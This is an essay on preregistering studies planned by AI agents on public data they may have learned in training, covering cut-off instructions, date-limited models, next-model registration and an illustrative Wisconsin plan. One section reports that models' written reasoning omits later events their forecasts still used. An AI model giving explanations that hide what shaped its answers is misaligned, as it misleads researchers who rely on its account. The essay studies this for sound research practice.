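These tests measure whether a model gives a different answer. Li and colleagues ran a more demanding test of whether its performance matches that of a model that doesn't know the answer. They gave nine models 477 questions from forecasting tournaments and scored each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Without an instruction, the models scored much better on events from before their cut-offs than on later ones. Telling them to use only knowledge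 from before 2023 closed 48% of that gap. The instruction worked best for business questions, where it closed 91% of the gap, and worst for politics, where it closed 33%. Li and colleagues suggest that heavily reported events are harder to suppress. If so, the instruction would be least useful for the most heavily published associations.

To check whether the later questions were simply harder, Li and colleagues compared two models on questions resolved in the last quarter of 2024. This was after GPT-5.1's cut-off but before DeepSeek-V3.2's, if the January date is right. DeepSeek did better, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204 (lower is better). On questions whose answers neither model could have known, DeepSeek did slightly worse, scoring 0.23 to GPT-5.1's 0.21. The difficulty of the questions can't easily explain this reversal, though the models also differ in other ways.

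Reading the model's reasoning doesn't reveal the problem. When Li and colleagues asked models to write out their reasoning under the pretended cut-off, more than 98% of the explanations didn't mention later events, but the forecasts still benefited from later knowledge. Models trained to reason showed a larger gap (0.097) than the others (0.067), although slightly more of their explanations avoided mentioning later events. An agent's plan for the vitamin D study could likewise give a respectable reason for every choice without mentioning any NHANES paper, even if those papers shaped the choices.

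Gao and colleagues found a more favourable result for reasoning models. With the same instruction, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 72.3% of the questions like the Olympics one, compared with 14.4% for GPT-4o. Both findings can be right, because a model that reasons well can work out what someone in 2018 would have expected and change its answer when the question offers two options, while its later knowledge can still influence a probability or a choice between two defensible regressions.

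### Models trained only on text up to a chosen date

Researchers in economics and finance call a related problem look-ahead bias, which occurs when a test of past forecasts uses information that was not available when the forecasts would have been made. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu describe a growing literature that tests language models' forecasts on periods their training data already cover. For example, a model asked to predict share prices from the news of 2015 may have learned from articles written in 2016.

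According to Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) in *Large Language Models*, researchers can avoid this and trust a model's measured accuracy if there is no "training leakage", meaning that overlap between the training text and their sample does not make the model look better than it is. Suppose a model predicts correctly for 90% of the documents it saw in training and 60% of the rest. If it saw 20% of all the documents of interest, its overall accuracy is 66%. But if the researcher's sample consists mainly of well-known documents, and the model saw 80% of the sample, its measured accuracy is 84%. Ludwig and colleagues compare this error to omitted-variable bias, because the researcher doesn't know which documents the model has seen.

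The condition concerns accuracy, but heavily used datasets create the same problem for an analysis plan. Researchers choose NHANES because it is large, public and well documented, which also makes it more likely than an obscure survey to be in the model's training text.

Sarkar and Vafa (2024) proposed using models pretrained only on language from before the period under study. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, built two series of such models, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT. When they used ChronoBERT to predict the next day's share returns from financial news, the risk-adjusted return was comparable to that from leading models without a date limit, and they concluded that look-ahead bias was modest in this application. They also say that the bias depends on both the model and the task, so the conclusion may not hold elsewhere. In their test, a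 separate statistical model turned ChronoBERT's output into predictions and could compensate for its weaker language understanding, but an agent that chooses its own control variables has no comparable correction.

For an old public dataset, a date-limited model can rule out prior exposure to the results, which none of the previous methods can do. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes an instruction-following version of ChronoGPT trained only on text available up to 1999. It can't have learned any result based on the Wisconsin graduates' answers from 2004.

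These models are small. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a series with yearly cut-offs and compares it mostly with models of 1 to 1.7 billion weights. Models of that size are unlikely to plan and code a whole study competently. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* acknowledges that the date limit reduces performance and presents its models mainly as a way to measure look-ahead bias. Developers also have to train a new model for each cut-off, and the guarantee holds only if the training documents are dated correctly.

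A small model could still help with a single decision. Researchers might ask both the 1999 model and a current agent whether to control for agreeableness. If their answers differed, the reason might be the current agent's exposure to the Wisconsin papers or its greater ability. Asking a third model, similar in size to the 1999 one but with no date limit, would help separate these explanations. A date limit also excludes legitimate discoveries, so the 1999 model might recommend a method that statisticians have since found faulty.

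### Registering a study for the next model

As noted earlier, an outcome lock can't prevent p-hacking when a language model serves as the measuring instrument, for example by labelling texts. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, by Maria Thomas, Kristina Gligorić and Nihar Shah, proposes a remedy that makes the outcome data genuinely new:

1. The researchers develop the whole procedure on current models.
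2. They register the procedure together with a rule for which future models are eligible.
3. They wait for the first eligible model released after the registration.
4. They run the registered procedure on that model and report the result.

The registration must include the full instructions given to the model, its settings, the exact texts, the statistical test and the treatment of unusable answers. The rule for eligible models must be precise enough that an outsider can tell whether a new release qualifies. It might list model families and set a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score. It should also cover what happens if a developer launches a new family or the chosen model gives too many unusable answers.

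Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with no effect to find. In one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by AI. The researchers assumed that none were, because the reviews predate widely available language models. They counted a configuration as a successful manipulation if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI. In the other task, models compared food diaries from 100 pairs of consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer in about half the pairs, and a configuration counted as successful if it chose the second day in at least 53% of them.

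They tried 11 configurations on 20 models from four companies. For each successful manipulation, they checked whether the same configuration also worked on the next model released. It failed in 17 of 23 cases (74%) for the reviews and 32 of 44 (73%) for the diaries. They had registered their experiment on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model released afterwards was Grok 4.20. Six of seven configurations that had worked on the model released just before the registration failed on Grok. Because the sample is so small, the approximate 95% interval for that failure rate is wide, from 49% to 97%.

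These rates don't show how much of an advantage the manipulation gave on the next model. For that, we need to know how often any configuration crossed the threshold, which can be counted from the published results:

| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| All usable results that crossed the threshold | 23 of 197 (12%) | 44 of 184 (24%) |
| Successful manipulations that crossed it again on the next model | 6 of 23 (26%) | 12 of 44 (27%) |

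For the diaries, a manipulation that succeeded on the old model was hardly more likely to work on the next one than any other configuration, which is what the protocol is meant to achieve. The remaining crossings are largely due to the lenient threshold, since a fair coin gives at least 53 heads in 100 tosses about 31% of the time. Only two of the 184 results reached the 59% that an ordinary test at the 5% level would require, and neither did so again on the next model. For the reviews, successful manipulations were about twice as likely as the average configuration to cross the threshold on the next model, so they kept part of their advantage.

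A determined researcher can slightly improve her odds of getting a manipulation past the protocol. If she registers the configuration that worked best on the latest model, or the one that has worked most often so far, the protocol still stops at least 60% of manipulations. If she restricts the eligible models to those from one company, it stops at least 50%, though this figure is based on few cases. She could also register many configurations privately and publish the one that worked. Registries discourage this by flagging near-duplicates or making registrations public after a delay, but they can't rule it out.

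The protocol does not seem to hide real effects. When Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries to create true differences, the next model detected them about as often as a repeat measurement by the same model. A researcher who registered on a random day during the study would have waited a median of only 10.3 days for an eligible release. Waiting without registering would achieve little, because she could search for a configuration that works on the new model. Four of the six models released after the registration had at least one such configuration.

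All of this evidence comes from two yes-or-no tasks with 100 items each. The protocol also doesn't make the model's measurements accurate. If every model misclassifies polished human writing as AI-generated, the next one will too, and its error will look like a confirmed finding. Ludwig and colleagues therefore require researchers who use models for measurement to check some of the output against a validation sample with known answers.

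The protocol also doesn't work for a model used as an analyst. When a model labels texts, the labels are the outcome data, and they don't exist until the new model produces them. In the NHANES study, the depression scores already exist. A new model will probably have a later training cut-off, so it may have learned from more papers about those scores, possibly including one that reports the first agent's analysis. It hardly matters which model runs the code if the researchers have registered every step of that analysis, but if they have left choices open, the newer model may have learned more about which ones give a significant result.

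### Copies of the same model, and holdouts from public data

A fresh session of the same model is blind to what an earlier session read in the outcome file, provided that nobody passes on the earlier session's notes. It may therefore look like a cheap substitute for a blinded human analyst.

It isn't blind to what the model learned in training, however. In the earlier example with five published outcomes, the informed agent had a 23% false-positive rate behind a lock. A second session that hasn't seen the first session's plan will probably pick the same outcome, because its weights contain the same five results. The agreement might impress a reader, but running more sessions wouldn't lower the 23% false-positive rate.

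Two sessions with the same model can give different answers without being independent, because models usually choose their words partly at random and can reach different answers from the same knowledge. When Kohler and colleagues reran two of their agents on the same papers, 25% to 32% of the matched coefficients differed between runs by more than 1.96 of the original standard errors.

A copy of the model is more useful for criticizing the plan than for choosing the analysis. Kirgis and colleagues gave one agent's finished draft to a fresh session that could see nothing else, and its review raised many of the objections that a human expert later made. A copy that reads only the plan can find an ambiguous exclusion rule even if it remembers the result. A model whose cut-off falls before the relevant papers appeared would be a better choice for choosing the analysis. The comparison between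 GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek suggests why, since the model with the earlier cut-off was forecasting events it had not learned about. A model from another company with the same cut-off has different weights, but it may well have been trained on the same NHANES papers.

Holding back part of a public dataset fails for the reason already given for human analysts, which is that a published result based on the whole dataset includes the people in the holdout. Suppose an agent registers an association because it learned of such a result in training. If the result was a false positive, it will be significant again in a holdout of half the data about 40% of the time.

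A smaller holdout overlaps less with the published result. With a holdout of 10% of the data, the false-positive rate falls to about 15%, but the holdout would detect only about 20% of the time a real effect that the full dataset would detect 80% of the time. Even a holdout that no published result includes can fail if the model was trained on its rows.

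## A registration filled in for a research agent

Suppose a researcher wants an agent to plan the Wisconsin study of religiosity and volunteering. The template by van den Akker and colleagues covers what she and her co-authors know about the data, but it has no field for a model's training. A newer template covers language models, though only as the subjects of a study.

### A template for experiments on AI agents

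Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, proposes a form for behavioural experiments in which language models replace human participants. A researcher might test whether models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an earlier number pull a later estimate towards it. She can vary the model, the wording of the prompt or the rule for discarding odd answers, and each new attempt costs pennies. To show how much these choices matter, Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an anchoring experiment on nine models. In some versions the effect was absent or reversed, and in others it was stronger than it usually is in people.

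Researchers who use her template give the exact model version, its settings, the date they used it and the full text of every prompt. They describe any documents the model can retrieve. They also disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts they tried and whether early results influenced the hypotheses. They attest that data collection has not begun.

That last promise is useful in Vaccaro's setting because the data don't exist until the researcher runs the models, but it doesn't help with answers that Wisconsin graduates gave in 2004. Her description of the template also includes no field for what an AI analyst learned in training, understandably, since the analyst in these experiments is normally a person.

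### The Wisconsin plan with an agent as planner

The table combines the two templates and adds fields that neither has, marked "new". Fields marked "adapted" are published fields whose purpose has been changed. All the answers are illustrative. The survey and its dates are real, but the model, the literature search and the probe results are invented.

| Field | Origin | Illustrative answer |
|---|---|---|
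| Model version and settings | Vaccaro | "Model M", version of 3 March 2026, default settings, used 1–9 September 2026. |
| Training cut-off | New | January 2026, according to the developer. Post-training may have included later text. |
| Release of the data | Questions 5–8 of van den Akker and colleagues, adapted | Participants answered in 2003–2005. The file was public years before the cut-off. |
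| Papers on the data | Question 17, adapted | The operator searched the survey's public bibliography. Four papers from before the cut-off use both the religion and the volunteering questions. None reports the planned association. |
| Memory probes: key variables | New | 40 five-option questions on each of six variables, where guessing gives about 8 correct. Whether the person volunteered: 15. The other five: 7 to 10. |
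| Memory probes: planned association | New | 20 of 20 fresh sessions answered "positive". So did 20 of 20 when asked about a survey released after the cut-off. |
| Web access and stored notes | Vaccaro, adapted | No web access. One folder with the codebook and a software manual. No notes from earlier sessions. |
| Earlier runs | Vaccaro and Question 17, adapted | Three planning runs, none with outcome data. The operator kept the third because the others had no rule for missing answers. Other people's runs: unknown. |
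| Operator's knowledge and prompt | Questions 17–18 and Vaccaro | She has never requested the data. In 2013 she heard a talk reporting that agreeable graduates are more prosocial. Her prompt, attached in full, tells the agent to control for agreeableness. |
| Safeguard | PCI Registered Reports, adapted | A threshold of 0.0005 for each outcome. Results with and without the control for agreeableness. |
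| Claim if the test passes | Question 22, adapted | "More religious graduates volunteered more. The model that planned this analysis may have learned related results in training." No claim of confirmation until a test on data released after the cut-off. |

The dates show that the agent may have learned the tutorial's own plan for this study, since van den Akker and colleagues published the tutorial in 2021 under an open licence. That gives the agent no direct knowledge of the planned association, because the tutorial doesn't report it. As noted earlier, the tutorial's agreeableness score includes extraversion items. If the codebook lists the items correctly and the agent's plan repeats the error, the agent has probably reproduced the tutorial.

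The probe results are harder to interpret. An agent that guessed every answer would get 15 or more of 40 right on a given variable about 0.8% of the time, and on at least one of six variables about 5% of the time. The score of 15 is therefore probably not luck, but it could reflect general knowledge of how often Americans volunteer just as well as exposure to the file. The 20 positive answers are even less informative, because earlier research in other samples mostly found that religious people volunteer more, and a model would give that answer about almost any survey. A probe for direction helps only when the result in the dataset differs from what the literature suggests. The operator would learn more by asking which of the three volunteering measures has the strongest association.

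The field for earlier runs matters because an operator could easily generate 50 plans and register the one that best suits what she knows. Vaccaro discusses critics who see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, and replies that the low cost makes preregistration necessary.

A small study of machine-learning students suggests that a form alone won't restrain people. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* describes a two-stage form that Jessica developed with Jake Hofman and three other colleagues. Researchers register the variables and the measure of success before training a predictive model, and the prediction method before opening the test data. Six doctoral students tried it on a survey of teenage depression. Asked what they would have done after a disappointing test result, half described steps that could have invalidated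 their estimates, such as retuning the model and testing it again. Jessica concludes that preregistration is "still an honor system". An agent's logs improve on an honor system only if the operator also keeps the logs from discarded runs.

### The safeguard and the claim

The tutorial's plan uses a threshold of 0.01 for each of the three outcomes. Suppose the agent learned of one related result that was significant at the 5% level. By the bound derived earlier, a threshold of 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.0005, keeps the false-positive rate of each planned test at or below 1%, however closely the two results are related.

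This protection makes a real association easier to miss. The tutorial gives an expected sample of 1,086 usable respondents for the number of kinds of organisation. If each extra point of religiosity went with 0.1 more kinds of organisation, the test would detect this 83% of the time at a threshold of 0.01, but only 50% of the time at 0.0005. These percentages assume that religiosity and the unexplained variation in the outcome both have a standard deviation of 1, and they ignore the control variables. No threshold corrects for a favourable choice of controls, so the registration also commits the operator to reporting the results with and without agreeableness.

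Under the tutorial's rule, the hypothesis is "fully supported" if all three tests pass and "partially supported" if one or two do. Partial support is too weak a standard for an agent that may already know how one of the outcomes behaves, so the claim in this example should require all three tests to pass.

The tutorial's plan also leaves a gap that an agent would have to fill after seeing the outcomes. The plan calls for taking the logarithm of volunteering hours if they are not normally distributed, and in a sample of over 1,000 they are almost certain to fail that check. Zero has no logarithm, so if anyone reported zero hours in a typical month, the agent would need to add a constant, drop those people or find another remedy. Running the code on invented data before registration would expose the problem.

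### The agent's bias-control level

This study could be at Level 5 if judged by access alone. Users of the Wisconsin data submit a form and receive a download link by email. If the archive keeps these requests, it can confirm that the operator made none before registering, and the agent's log can show that the agent opened only the codebook and the manual. But neither record shows what the model learned in training.

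Levels 2 to 5 all require authors to prove or certify that they have not observed some or all of the key variables. Nobody can certify that for a model trained after the file became public. The operator can certify from her logs that the agent has not run the planned analyses, which is the condition for Level 1. To rule out Level 0, she also has to search the literature for papers from before the cut-off that report the planned association, because the model may know the outcome from them. The illustrative agent could therefore claim Level 1, provided her search missed nothing. Level 1 would rule out automatic acceptance at some journals on the PCI Registered Reports list, including one in cognitive psychology that requires Level 5.

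Claiming the higher Level 5 would defeat the purpose of the levels, because the agent made most of the choices they are meant to protect. A literal reading of the guidance would still allow it. PCI Registered Reports defines its levels by what "the authors" have accessed or observed, and an AI system usually can't be an author, so the agent's training wouldn't count. ECPR, the European Consortium for Political Research, gives the common reason that authors must be accountable for their work. For the same reason, the operator has to sign the template's statement of integrity herself.

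A study with several parts, such as two datasets, takes the lowest level of any part. This rule could reasonably extend to people and models, so that a team takes the level of its most exposed member who can influence the plan. An operator at Level 5 and an agent at Level 1 would then form a Level 1 team. Replacing the agent with a model trained only on text up to 1999 would return the team to Level 5, but the operator would still have to declare the talk she heard.

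A second model that only runs the registered code needn't count as an analyst, because it makes no choices. It would count if the code failed and the model had to repair it. PCI Registered Reports lets authors join or leave after in-principle acceptance without asking for approval. If a model joins or leaves, the operator should at least record the change, since a new model may have learned different results.

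### Whether unknown exposure should count as exposure

Placing the agent at Level 1 treats unknown exposure as exposure. One reason is that human authors who can't prove they had no access to the data can still certify this from memory and their own files, but nobody on the project can do so for a model. A clean probe result is only weak evidence against exposure. In the earlier example, it lowered the probability of exposure only from 50% to 46%.

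Counting unknown exposure as no exposure would also reward secrecy. Suppose one developer publishes its training text and a search finds the Wisconsin file in it, while another publishes nothing. The second developer's model would receive the better level.

The main objection is that this treatment would bar agents from confirmatory work on almost any public dataset. Most public datasets are older than the training cut-offs of current models, and for a popular one, somebody has probably published on every obvious question, which would put the study at Level 0. The treatment is also harsher than the one for people, since a researcher who has forgotten a paper can truthfully certify that she doesn't know its result. It also gives operators a reason to present an agent's plan as their own. Agents4Science's *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* similarly says that bans on AI authorship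 encourage researchers to hide or minimise what AI contributed.

The strength of the objection depends on the dataset. In the example with five published outcomes, an agent behind a lock had a false-positive rate of 23% if it knew the results and 5% if it didn't. The average rate is about 13% if the probability that it knows them is 46%, and about 7% if the probability is 10%. The objection is much weaker for NHANES than for an obscure survey with few papers, where it is fair and an operator who documents how little has been published could argue for a milder safeguard.

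Assuming exposure is still the better default, because the operator chooses both the model and the data and can sometimes remove doubt about whether the model has seen the data by using data released after its training cut-off. PCI Registered Reports accepts Level 1 plans if they include countermeasures. At Level 0, the agent can still run a registered analysis, as long as the operator calls it exploratory.

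### Rules for registrations written by AI systems

As of October 2026, no journal, registry or conference appears to have a rule on what a registration written by an AI system must include about the system's training. The closest rules cover access to the data, deviations from the plan or disclosure of AI use.

According to the June 2026 press release *Nature expands Registered Reports across all disciplines*, *Nature* reviews plans for secondary analyses before the researchers access the data. The illustrative study could meet that condition no matter what its model had already learned. In *Pre-Analysis Plans (PAP) Policy Change*, Reiter and Berinsky (2026) announced that authors in the *American Journal of Political Science* must clearly note any differences between the article and the plan. This rule would reveal where an agent departed from its plan, but not whether it had based the plan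 on results it remembered.

Conferences for AI-written research come closer. Agents4Science, which required an AI system as the main author, asked human co-authors to document their contributions. CAISc 2026, which recognises AI systems as authors and reviewers, requires checklists on AI involvement, reproducibility and responsibility. Questions about the training cut-off and memory probes would fit easily into such a checklist.

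Registries have been more concerned with the volume of AI-generated content and with AI as a tool. According to the Center for Open Science's *evaluating ai impact on open research infrastructure*, AI-generated content could overwhelm free services such as the Open Science Framework. *REPORTING AI-ASSISTED METHODS IN PROSPERO-REGISTERED ONCOLOGY SLR PROTOCOLS* examined 53,005 cancer-related plans in PROSPERO, a registry of systematic reviews, for mentions of AI tools, and called for better registry fields.

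*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* recommends building its next-model protocol into autonomous research systems. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes requiring AI scientists to register their hypotheses in a machine-readable repository before starting any simulation or automated laboratory test. For secondary data, the agent would have to register before opening the outcome file. The paper also suggests training later AI scientists on the registered hypotheses so that they propose a wider range of ideas. If developers included the results in that training, later agents would start with direct exposure to the answers.
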